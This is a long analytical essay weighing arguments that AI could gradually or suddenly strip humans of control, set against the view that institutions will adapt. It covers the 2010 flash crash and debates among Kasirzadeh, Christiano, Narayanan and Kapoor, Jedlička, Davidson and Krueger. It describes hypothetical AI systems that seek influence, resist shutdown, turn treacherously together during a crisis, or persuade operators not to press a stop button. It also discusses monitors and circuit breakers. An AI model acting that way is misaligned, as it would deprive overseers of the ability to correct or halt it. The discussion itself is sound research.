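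After the last cut, someone in the accounts department spends two days a week comparing 200 orders with a checklist. The two experienced reviewers have left, and nobody in the firm can do their old job or teach it. The firm now controls the checking in name only, and the step that caused this also saved the least.

The manager had a reasonable case for that last cut. Keeping the two reviewers would have cost an extra $72,000 a year. If there is a 1% chance each year that the firm will need to resume full checking, keeping them is worthwhile only if being unable to resume would cost more than $7.2 million. The manager might also expect to hire reviewers from elsewhere, which works only until other firms have made the same calculation and there are no reviewers left to hire. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls this loss of the people who can maintain a system "capability debt".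 It argues that organisations save money immediately but suffer later, when they need skills they have stopped training people in.

In a March 2026 post, *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a more general reason why such sums mislead people. Economists tend to ask what is rational at the margin, but political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. Ngo roughly defines autonomy as not relying on others, or being able to survive and pursue one's plans even when others turn hostile. In one of his examples, free trade, American companies moved manufacturing abroad because it was cheaper, until most US military supply chains depended on production in China, the rival the US might need those supplies to fight. AI is only one of the post's five cases, and Ngo doesn't argue there for gradual disempowerment as such. But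 the purchasing manager makes the same mistake on a small scale by counting what the reviewers catch in a normal month and ignoring what they would be worth in a very bad one.

The example is deliberately bleak. In a real firm, an auditor or insurer might insist on more checking, or staff could keep up the skill by processing a week's orders by hand each year. And a firm that can't check its stationery orders hasn't lost control of anything very important. The worry is that managers will make the same calculation about welfare claims or the electricity grid.

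### What people have observed and what is conjecture

People have observed the early steps in this process. Delegation to AI is growing fast, firms under competition adopt cheaper methods, and labour's share of income has fallen, though automation is only one proposed cause of that fall. *Resolving the automation paradox* lists others, including weaker unions, changes in market structure and an ageing population.

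The middle links of the argument have partial support. Rentier states and the history of democracy fit the idea that governments treat people better when they need them, but governments also support pensioners they don't need, and North Korea treats its people badly despite needing them. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* challenges the argument's starting point. If institutions serve people less well today than Kulveit and colleagues assume, people may already lack the means of correcting them, which the argument expects to be lost only later. Duvenaud partly agrees, and calls human control over states "already very weak in a lot of ways". If so, people have less control left to lose, but their present safety depends more on being needed, which AI threatens.

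The last steps of the argument are conjecture, because nobody has seen losses of control in the economy, politics and culture reinforce each other until people could not reverse them. The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving, and Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios take uninterrupted progress for granted. The pace of progress in 2026 makes that assumption more plausible for the next few years than for the next few decades.

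People may also stay cheaper than machines in some jobs, or customers may prefer them. Many patients will want a human nurse, and a couple may want a human to officiate their wedding. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that before AI works alone, people will compete with teams of humans and AI that still need their human members. If enough people stay in work that matters, the argument fails at its third claim, or control would at least take much longer to lose.

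How much influence people keep through their jobs depends on what happens when they stop working. A strike by crane operators at a large port forces the government to negotiate within days, whereas couples can play recordings if wedding singers strike. Jobs that people keep because customers like a human touch would mostly resemble the singers' work, providing an income but no power over anyone else. These jobs would also depend on customers having money, which would need to come from investments or the state if wages had fallen elsewhere. A country could therefore have nearly full employment even though its workers had lost most of their bargaining power. Human nurses, engineers and soldiers whom nobody could replace at short notice would be much better evidence against the argument that people would lose control than a low unemployment rate.

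Supporters differ on how slow the process would be. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz treats gradual loss of control as the baseline if nothing more dramatic happens first, and doubts that humans would survive it for long. Duvenaud thinks a mixture of gradual and sudden loss is most likely, in which people's connections to the state weaken for some years, perhaps until machines do much of the military's work, and then a coup or some other quick seizure of power takes away their remaining influence.

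## The case that slow dependence would end in sudden collapse

Duvenaud's mixture of gradual and sudden loss ends with somebody seizing power. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, gradual and sudden loss are two stages of one process, which doesn't require anyone to seize power. AI causes many small harms over the years, and together they weaken society's ability to recover from shocks. Society then collapses permanently after a shock it could once have absorbed.

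Power grids already fail in roughly this way. When one line goes down, its load moves to neighbouring lines. If those lines have spare capacity, customers notice nothing. If they are near their limits, they fail too and pass on an even larger load. The first fault can be identical in both cases, so studying only that fault would explain little about why the blackout happened.

AI could lead a society to give up its backups, such as spare staff, paper records and second suppliers, because they look like waste in an ordinary year. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, a specialist in food and water security warns that by over-relying on any one technique "you reduce your own inherent resilience". For example, a farmer who lets one program water every field may get better harvests for years, until the program makes the same mistake in every field.

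The slow stage would also be hard to see. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is kind and would pass a safety check, but after many conversations the person may find it harder to consider any other explanation. Researchers who noticed the change would struggle to identify its cause, since isolation could be the reason for the heavy chatbot use. The paper presents this as a possibility to investigate and doesn't claim that repeated use is generally harmful.

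### Kasirzadeh's blackout of 2040

Kasirzadeh's worked example takes place in 2040 and has the name "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms it combines.

| Harm | The situation by 2040 | Its part in the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| **M**anipulation | AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as the person reacts. | People whom propaganda has divided get in the way of efforts to restore order. |
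| **I**nsecurity | Criminals link hacked household devices into networks that can attack power grids. Small laboratories design pathogens with AI, and forged messages look real. | A cyberattack starts the collapse. |
| **S**urveillance and loss of **T**rust | Democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people censor themselves. | Distrust turns into unrest. |
| **E**conomic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% hold over 70% of the world's wealth. | Markets that were already unstable crash. |
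| **R**ights infringement | AI systems single people out unfairly, and nobody has to answer for it. | Kasirzadeh gives it no separate role. |

An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the markets, and riots follow. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make errors that used to be minor but now do serious damage. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

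The trigger is the weakest part of this story. According to the hypothesis, a modest shock could bring down a society that is fragile enough, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. A story in which society collapsed in 2040 after an ordinary winter storm would illustrate the idea better. Kasirzadeh also describes the links between the harms without measuring them, and calls for computer simulations to test them.

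Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. The reply is that today's world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm spreads quickly but not that it would be permanent, because most economies were growing again within two years and the same connections helped distribute vaccines.

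### Christiano's second scenario

The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* gives a reason people might be unable to rebuild. Besides the gradual loss of control described in the first part, it considers AI systems that seek influence and at first gain it by being useful. Now and then one fails openly. For example, an automated company might run off with the money, or a police system might resist being shut down. People deal with these cases one at a time, and Christiano worries that if they do this well, they may never see a medium-sized failure that might have persuaded them to pay for a real solution.

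The turning point comes when society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Before then, an influence-seeking system does best by cooperating, because people would repair any damage it caused and replace the system. Afterwards, it can expect to gain more influence from a breakdown than from continuing to cooperate. The systems don't need to conspire, because their incentives all change in the same way, and a war, natural disaster or cyberattack gives them all an opportunity to act at the same time. As a few systems go wrong, they create conditions that others weren't trained for, and those start failing too. A reader's review of the essay describes this as the "treacherous turn", but happening "piecemeal across Society".

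Kasirzadeh's version doesn't require AI systems to have hidden aims. The failures coincide because the systems are connected, and this could happen even if each one were trying to carry out its assigned task. This makes the slow stage easier to believe, since nobody has yet shown that deployed AI has lasting hidden aims, but it makes the ending harder to believe. Survivors in Christiano's version face capable systems that resist removal, whereas in Kasirzadeh's nothing opposes the engineers repairing the grid, so the collapse would be permanent only if the damage were beyond repair.

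Christiano also describes a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders discover that they have been in control only in name for some time. They give an order, the automated forces don't carry it out, and the leaders can respond only through systems with the same fault.

The slow stage might be quite short. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who used to expect something like Christiano's scenario, now considers a messier one more likely. In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), dangers such as war, misuse, a corporate power grab and rogue AI all grow within six months to three years. Everyone acts plausibly under pressure, and one of these dangers leads to catastrophe. The main weakness in this scenario is a lack of time to prepare, and lost skills matter much less.

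### An invented example: the capacity to cope

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country's capacity to run essential services without automation starts at 100 and falls by 10% a year. After *t* years it is 100 × 0.9^*t*. Suppose also that recovering from a serious shock requires a capacity of 50.

| Year | Capacity | Lost that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 81 | 9 |
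| 3 | 73 | 8 |
| 4 | 66 | 7 |
| 5 | 59 | 7 |
| 6 | 53 | 6 |
| 7 | 48 | 5 |

The country crosses the threshold in year seven, the year with the smallest loss so far. Nobody notices, because the automation still works. A shock that the country would have survived in year six would now cause it to collapse.

Surviving a smaller shock could give ministers false confidence. If a minor shock needs a capacity of only 30, the country still gets through it in year ten, when its capacity is 35. Ministers could then believe the country is well prepared, although it lost the ability to survive a larger shock three years earlier.

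The result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody restores lost capacity. If drills and training restore six points a year, capacity levels off at 60 and never crosses the threshold. It therefore matters how fast unused skills fade and whether anyone pays for the drills. In reality, there would also be many thresholds instead of one. A hospital might manage with paper records for a week, while the payment system could not manage at all.

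### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Share trading is a real case of slow automation followed by a sudden break. On the key day of the 1987 crash, investors traded a little over 600 million shares in companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange. On 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, they traded 10.3 billion, according to *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010), Senate testimony by the then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). By then, much of the trading took place between computers. That day, 17 high-frequency firms, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, accounted for 40–50% of dollar volume, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser.

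Investors were already nervous about Greece's finances when, at 2:32 pm, one firm's program began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the S&P 500 share index. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, valued them at more than $4 billion. The program had no limit on price or time, so it sold too fast for ordinary buyers to keep up.

The Dow Jones index was 3.9% below the previous day's close at 2:42 and 9.2% below it at 2:47. Procter & Gamble fell by as much as 36%, and some shares sold for a penny. An automatic safeguard had stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The Dow regained 543 points in about a minute and a half and ended the day down 3.2%.

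Some investors lost money permanently. Shares worth about $56 billion changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The exchanges cancelled only trades at prices more than 60% away from the 2:40 price, over 20,000 in all, so someone who had sold at half price did not recover the loss.

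The best evidence for the accumulative view is that total offers to buy E-Minis had been shrinking for hours before the plunge. They fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to under 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 by 2:40 and roughly 1,000 a few minutes later. Offers close to the current price, which traders could see, stayed steady through most of the afternoon, so the usual measure looked normal while the market lost nearly all its ability to absorb a large sale. Berman also found that many firms had sensibly stopped trading because prices were moving so fast that they suspected faulty data. By protecting themselves, they left even fewer buyers.

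Having people to fall back on didn't clearly help either. When a share's price moved too far, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in it and switched from computers to an auction run by a person. Other exchanges kept trading at full speed, and critics thought orders went there instead. Schapiro left open whether the slowdown had helped. A hospital that returned to paper while its suppliers and insurers stayed automated might have a similar problem.

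The exchanges then agreed on a common rule to pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The rule first covered S&P 500 companies. By October, the SEC had extended it to about a thousand large companies and some funds, and the rule had paused trading in about a dozen shares. The SEC had also proposed a single record of all orders at the end of May. Without one, its staff needed until mid-August to collect the data for one afternoon of trading. This delay is a modern case of Wiener's complaint that people understand a fast machine too late.

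The quick recovery from the 2010 crash counts against the accumulative view. The market was working again within twenty minutes, and the rules improved within months. In October 1987, when trading was much less automated, the Dow fell 22.6% in a day and took more than a year to recover, although computer programs contributed to that crash too. Buyers in 2010 also disappeared within a single day, so that crash is good evidence of a sudden break but weak evidence that automation had damaged the market over many years.

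But a stock market is unusually easy to repair. An exchange can pause trading for five seconds and cancel the worst trades that evening. If an intensive care ward loses power for a day, nobody can undo the harm to its patients.

### Whether a collapse is a loss of control

Systems stop working in a collapse, but in the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, they may keep working very well even though people can no longer steer them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes that may overlap, and requires a separate argument for each. By that standard, Kasirzadeh's scenario is an argument for collapse, and it would need a further argument to show that people had lost control to AI.

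A collapse might even end people's dependence on AI, because AI needs chip factories, data centres and a steady supply of electricity. After the blackouts Kasirzadeh describes, many AI systems would be off. The survivors might be cold and hungry, but they would make their own decisions. At first they would have very little effective control over anything, though no machine would prevent them from regaining it.

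Writers on AI risk often blur sudden collapse with a gradual loss of influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as weaknesses building up until an event triggers a catastrophe, but its example is AI displacing workers, which needs no trigger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists mass unemployment among accumulative risks, though a society with mass unemployment needn't collapse. The difference affects what governments should do, because a country with generators, paper records and trained staff could survive a blackout and its people could still lose their influence over employers and ministries that no longer needed them.

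Dependence connects the two, however. A government that couldn't function for a week without its AI systems can't credibly threaten to switch them off. In the invented example, a capacity of 48 would weaken the country's position in any dispute with its AI suppliers, even if no shock came.

### Survival without a warning

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Vredenburgh applies Kasirzadeh's distinction to a debate about how humanity might survive AI. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had described four ways, any one of which is enough in their model: AI might never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, people might ban it, its goals might be harmless, or people might reliably catch dangerous systems.

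Vredenburgh objects that the first isn't enough if risks accumulate. Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, companies could spend the next thirty years building today's models into banks, courts and power stations. The outcomes Vredenburgh has in mind include lost autonomy and lives of very low wellbeing as well as extinction. On this reading, collapse is only one of the outcomes that accumulating risks could lead to.

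Cappelen and colleagues think a ban is more likely to come from a serious accident than from calm reflection. Vredenburgh finds this less convincing for risks that accumulate, and gives the example of banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Over decades, banks kept less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so early failures didn't lead to stricter rules. A rule against taking serious risks may not help either, because each new use of AI adds too little risk to break it.

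Since the crisis, central banks have relied on stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive an imagined shock. A hospital could do something similar by running for a weekend without its AI systems. In the invented example, only a test like this can distinguish year seven from year six before a real shock occurs.

People would still have to act on the result. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a March 2026 post by Ihor Kendiukhov, argues that AI that is only slightly superhuman could defeat humanity because people would ignore or play down the warnings. One of its examples is a bug that made an OpenAI model produce as much sexually explicit text as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only after the training run had finished. The example shows carelessness, but nobody ignored a warning, and the post is mostly about AI that has plainly bad goals and willing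 human helpers, not about slow dependence.

The exchanges proposed the new pause within two weeks of the 2010 crash, a much better response than Kendiukhov would predict. But they were reacting to a plunge that every investor had seen, whereas a hospital that failed its weekend test would have only a report recommending that it hire more staff.

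## The case that people and institutions will adapt and stay in control

The hospital that failed its weekly test might still hire the staff. Its insurer could insist on it, or a bad outage at another hospital could frighten the board into paying. Every account of lost control so far depends on corrections like these failing or coming too late. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect enough of them to work. They argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025 and that readers often contrast with *AI 2027*.

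They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They object to treating AI as a separate species that decides its own future, and argue that people can keep control of it without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". They describe what they consider the median outcome but give no probabilities.

### Invention, application and spread

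A better model changes little until somebody builds a product with it and other people change how they work to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish invention, which produces new methods such as large language models, from innovation, which turns methods into applications, and diffusion, which spreads those applications through workplaces and institutions. Different constraints limit the speed of each. A laboratory may train a model that reads X-rays well, but a hospital still has to buy a product, train its doctors and settle who is liable for a missed tumour.

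The number of people who use AI can also overstate how much they rely on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old and are a poor guide to current use. But a count of weekly users still doesn't distinguish someone who asks for one recipe from someone who delegates half their job.

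Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child mistreatment. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods with few inputs, partly because complex models are hard to check. A tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. In hospitals, the tool missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. This failure explains why regulators are cautious, but it also shows that hospitals can adopt a complex model before anyone finds the flaw.

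Self-driving cars fit the argument better. They took more than two decades to develop, because each version had to be safe enough to drive before it could collect the data for the next one. Waymo, which was careful, came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think Waymo succeeded partly because of its safety. The sample is only a few companies, and they admit it is still unclear how much Tesla's aggressive approach has hurt it. Still, competition in this market did not simply reward the companies that removed human checks fastest, the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear.

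If powerful AI spreads this slowly, people have decades to notice problems, and a system has to work well on small jobs before anyone trusts it with large ones. These safeguards wouldn't stop a system that behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

### Jobs that consist of controlling AI

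They also predict that people will spend a growing share of their work controlling AI. Factory work has already changed in this way. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution were manual, whereas many factory workers today monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns.

People can have this kind of control without approving everything an AI system does. Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring such approval usually fails, because the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or the firm loses to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it passes a safety limit. Engineers can also give each system access only to what its task requires and make its actions reversible. Much of the work would also be specifying what people want done, as it is when commissioning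 software.

Narayanan uses software engineering as evidence in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at ICML. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. AI has mainly sped up the writing, which was perhaps a third of the work. If a project took 90 hours, split equally among the three parts, and AI wrote the code instantly, people would still need to do 60 hours of work, so the firm couldn't manage with a tenth of its engineers. Narayanan compares these workers to crane operators, who decide where the load goes while the machine lifts it.

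How well this would work depends partly on the gap in ability between the operator and the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. A critical reply, *ai is not normal technology*, argues that events have falsified both predictions or soon will. Persuasion matters more here, because an AI system that could talk its operator out of pressing the stop button would defeat many of the controls Narayanan and Kapoor list, though a circuit breaker that needs no human decision would still work.

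### Where they accept accumulating harm

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI could do great damage without any single disaster, for example through job losses in particular occupations, concentration of power, mass surveillance, a declining free press and democratic backsliding. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these risks matter far more than a machine takeover. They compare this shift in emphasis to Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. But Kasirzadeh's story depends heavily on people such as cyberattackers, while Narayanan and Kapoor's concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism".

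They disagree with Kasirzadeh about how bad the result would be, calling such risks extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential". The essay offers very little argument for that judgement, which needs support because several of the harms would damage the institutions that are supposed to correct them. A country whose newspapers have closed and whose courts have lost their independence will be slower to notice the next problem and less able to fix it.

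Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover, mainly as a defence against possible catastrophes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they conceded that they should have made its role against more diffuse risks clearer.

### The position in November 2026

The position has changed most on AI that does AI research. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. They didn't consider it a crux because they thought the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the system, such as clinical trials and laws. By the ICML keynote, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurred. He also thought self-improvement could be achieved in the laboratory, though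 without immediately putting everyone out of work.

On 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They restated their view that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than capability will. They hold this view even though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to be widely available. They also take self-improvement seriously enough to want early warnings of it, and they call resilience the most neglected defence.

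The title refers to a chart that groups people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. Kapoor and colleagues think many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, take only the potential seriously. They think people who want to fit AI into existing professions and rules take only the obstacles seriously. They want more work from people who take both seriously.

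They doubt that self-improvement is close because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. But this experiment tested whether agents could do research alone. Even if they can't, a company could automate most of its research if much of the work consists of experiments with measurable results.

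The new programme is in some tension with the 2025 argument, in which slow institutions were a large part of the reason not to expect sudden change. Kapoor and colleagues now ask how to make drug testing faster and criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They grant that delay "can buy valuable time", and a faster trial needn't be less careful. But somebody has to decide which delays protect people and which only waste their time, and firms that profit from speed will have a strong interest in that decision.

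### Jedlička and the missing resistance

Narayanan and Kapoor say more about firms and regulators than about public protest. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the accounts of gradual loss of control leave out protest too. His *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) criticised Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that makes the trend worse. In their accounts, job losses weaken workers politically, which leads to more job losses. Jedlička wants them to include the opposite loop, in which job losses cause strikes and new laws that slow further losses.

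The criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider how people fall back on unions, parliaments and newspapers, and argue that AI would weaken these together. Jedlička is right that there is little about open conflict in either account. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI, a few protesters have gone on hunger strike, and some opponents have tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Many of the workers under threat this time are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Whom the public blames for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused it.

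Mobilisation against AI also provokes opposition. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", including employees and suppliers of AI companies, who depend on the industry's growth and defend it against those who have lost their work. Children who grow up with affectionate AI companions might join the loyalists or come to resent being watched and guided all day. The conflict would take different forms in the United States, China and the European Union, which makes a smooth worldwide decline in human control less likely.

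Jedlička also stresses lock-in, in which an early choice becomes very hard to reverse. Britain used the Gauge Act of 1846 to settle a commercial fight over the width of railway tracks, and in America the Union's victory in the Civil War helped to replace more than twenty gauges with a common one. Early rules about AI could last just as long. But lock-in could either protect human control or weaken it. A law that keeps human judges in court could become as hard to remove as a contract that puts every court's records into one company's AI system.

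### A break caused by expectation

Jedlička's most original claim is that society could change abruptly before the technology does. A rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, a belief that vastly more capable AI is about to arrive could move voters, unions and governments to act, whether or not it is true.

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI development sets off runaway change. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which responses to that prospect become strong enough to redirect the development, use or governance of AI. Ordinary protest and regulatory delay don't count. Predictions of runaway AI could then provoke enough opposition to prevent it.

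People would benefit most from acting on an expected threat early, while employers and governments still needed them. But they are most likely to act when the threat is dramatic. A forecast of superintelligence in 2027 can draw a crowd of protesters, while a purchasing department's decision to read 2% of its orders instead of 10% probably can't.

Jedlička accepts that resistance could fail. The Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, governments may suppress an uprising and so strengthen the existing order for decades, and some paths may still end in disempowerment. Society could also follow a gradual scenario for years before unrest broke out with little warning. Jedlička doesn't define how strong a response must be to count as a social singularity, so almost any future would be consistent with the idea. The idea is a good reason to distrust forecasts in which nobody fights back, but it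 does little to help predict who would win.

### Why correction could still fail

Resistance that succeeds locally can still lose to competition. If unions in one country keep people in jobs that AI does more cheaply, customers may buy from another country. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such races are old and that governments know how to stop them. Garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat companies all once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. They also don't expect a general race between countries, because a country that adopts AI carelessly mostly hurts itself. They compare this to nuclear power, where local danger led to a backlash rather than a race.

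That answer works well for accidents but is weaker for a loss of human influence, which causes no sudden disaster and may not hurt the firm or ministry responsible. The essay also excludes military AI, although governments would be least willing to fall behind there.

Slow adaptation is also a problem, because the slow spread of a technology helps only if people correct its harms faster than it spreads. Factories needed about forty years to gain much from electricity, and for decades after cars appeared, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where the cause of a harm is hard to prove, research remains contested and regulators have been slow. A gradual loss of control would resemble the harms of social media much more than a car crash. People did adapt to cars, though, and they might adapt to AI if it spread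 as slowly.

The strongest objection is that AI may also take over the work of keeping AI under control. This objection doesn't depend on an arms race or unusually fast adoption, and most of it follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument. Their methods of control include language models that judge whether a proposed action is safe, and simple AI systems that oversee more capable ones. They expect market forces to keep AI under control because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. But a firm that wants fewer errors has no reason to care whether a person or a program catches them, so the market can reward reliable AI without keeping it under human control.

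Suppose AI later does 20 of the 30 hours of deciding and 25 of the 30 hours of delivery in the 90-hour project. People are left with 15 hours, and they would probably spend many of them reading AI-written summaries. Each step could reduce errors and save money.

Narayanan argues that evaluation is hard to automate because it takes judgement that nobody can score automatically. That may well be true of good evaluation, but people evidently hand over judgement before machines are good at it. In the same keynote, Narayanan warns that AI researchers are rushing to automate the review of one another's papers, which would give up control over the field's direction, and that companies want customers to use agents as black boxes. Narayanan wants policy to prevent this, and considers a world of AI-run companies dystopian even if the AI is aligned. On this point, the normal-technology view, which the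 2025 guide calls "as much a prescription as a prediction", is mostly a prescription.

Automated control would also make the other problems harder to solve. Governments can end a race between firms, and institutions can catch up after thirty years, but only if they have people who understand the systems well enough to know what to change. Control work is supposed to train those people and to be the work employers would still need them for.

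## Would AI that does what its users want prevent a gradual loss?

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even to aligned AI. Many people who take the risk of an AI takeover seriously don't believe this. They argue that if AI does what people want, and people want to stay in charge, it is hard to see how people would lose control.

Tom Davidson set out this criticism at length in August 2025 in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he describes as very rough. He finds the gradual story convincing only if the AI is misaligned or if power ends up with a small group. He agrees that most people could lose their influence through ordinary competition, without anyone staging a coup, but he doubts that presidents, company heads and large shareholders would lose theirs too.

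### Owners, audiences and rulers

Davidson argues that if AI does all the work, nobody will earn a wage, but the income will still go to the people who own the machines. Competition might force an investor to let an AI system manage a portfolio without supervision, but it wouldn't force the investor to let the system keep the profits. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could keep making copies until each copy earned little more than its running costs, so the systems would save very little. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50%. To protect people who don't own the machines, Davidson suggests that the state give each person money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. They would then have an income without needing a new payment every year.

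Kulveit replied that such schemes make people depend more on the state, which has to enforce property rights and collect the taxes. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more than they do today. Another reply was that a worker who loses their savings can still earn, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Shares and votes protect people only while the state enforces them, and a state that needs nobody's work has less reason to do so. This is a strong argument that ordinary owners could lose control, but a much weaker one that the people who command the state would.

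On culture, Davidson grants that AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but he expects people with money to decide what sells. People harmed by AI entertainment would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. A reader of the post commented that the French court put up with Voltaire's hostile opinions because no writer who flattered aristocrats was as witty. With AI, a group that had only 1% of the money might still produce content about as engaging as everyone else's, so people could choose content that was on their side.

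Kulveit thinks this treats people's tastes as fixed, when culture largely forms them. His example is anonymous accounts that post about American politics from India and Pakistan. The people who run them have hardly any money, but Kulveit believes they influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that make culture, and so will control what shapes their tastes. But people already own the companies that produce clickbait, and a shareholder has a say in the company's profits without choosing what anyone comes to believe.

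Davidson's argument about the state is his strongest. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. They deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single encounter, and they could ask truthful AI systems where their rivalry was heading. Davidson can't see a concrete way that competition would push these people into giving up their power.

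David Krueger, who co-wrote the original paper, finds it quite easy to see how people could lose control even if AI does what its users want. Negotiations can fail even when every side would gain from cooperating, because nothing settles how to split the gains. Leaders may also accept a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then leaves their AI free to do anything. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others, who must keep up now if they want influence later.

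Commenters on the original paper put this disagreement more precisely by comparing two groups of people, each with its own AI systems. One group tells its AI to gain as much power as possible, while the other adds the condition that its human members must stay in charge. In an example with invented numbers, the groups start out equal. If the careful group loses a fifth of its resources once to meet the condition, and both groups then grow at the same rate, it keeps 44% of the total indefinitely. If the condition instead slows its growth to 25% a year while the other group grows at 30%, its share falls to 31% after 20 years and 12% after 50.

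Davidson's side expects the disadvantages of staying in charge to be small or temporary, since an owner needn't supervise an AI system to benefit from it. Krueger expects large trade-offs between safety and performance. If each new model needs expensive checks before anyone can trust it, the disadvantages will be permanent. Nobody has good evidence yet about which view is closer to the truth for very capable systems.

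### The tenfold estimate

Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment are "10X less likely than extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe". Both of the more likely outcomes can also happen gradually. Competition could slowly strip nearly everyone of influence and leave a tiny elite in charge, which would be extreme power concentration, or people could slowly lose control to misaligned AI in a way that ends in catastrophe. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that gradual loss of control is ten times less likely than a sudden takeover.

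Davidson doesn't make clear whether he is comparing these cases with each of the other dangers or with both together, and he gives no absolute figure. If he means both together, someone who put the other two at 20% in total would put these cases at 2%. Few people would ignore a 2% risk of losing control. Krueger objected that Davidson was requiring gradual loss of control to be as likely as a takeover, when it needs only to be likely enough to deserve attention. Davidson qualified the post in response.

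Davidson would also leave most of the work on gradual loss until later. People may not get a second chance after a takeover, but they can study a gradual problem as it develops and use AI to help them respond. Waiting is sensible only if they still have the power to respond by then.

### What counts as aligned

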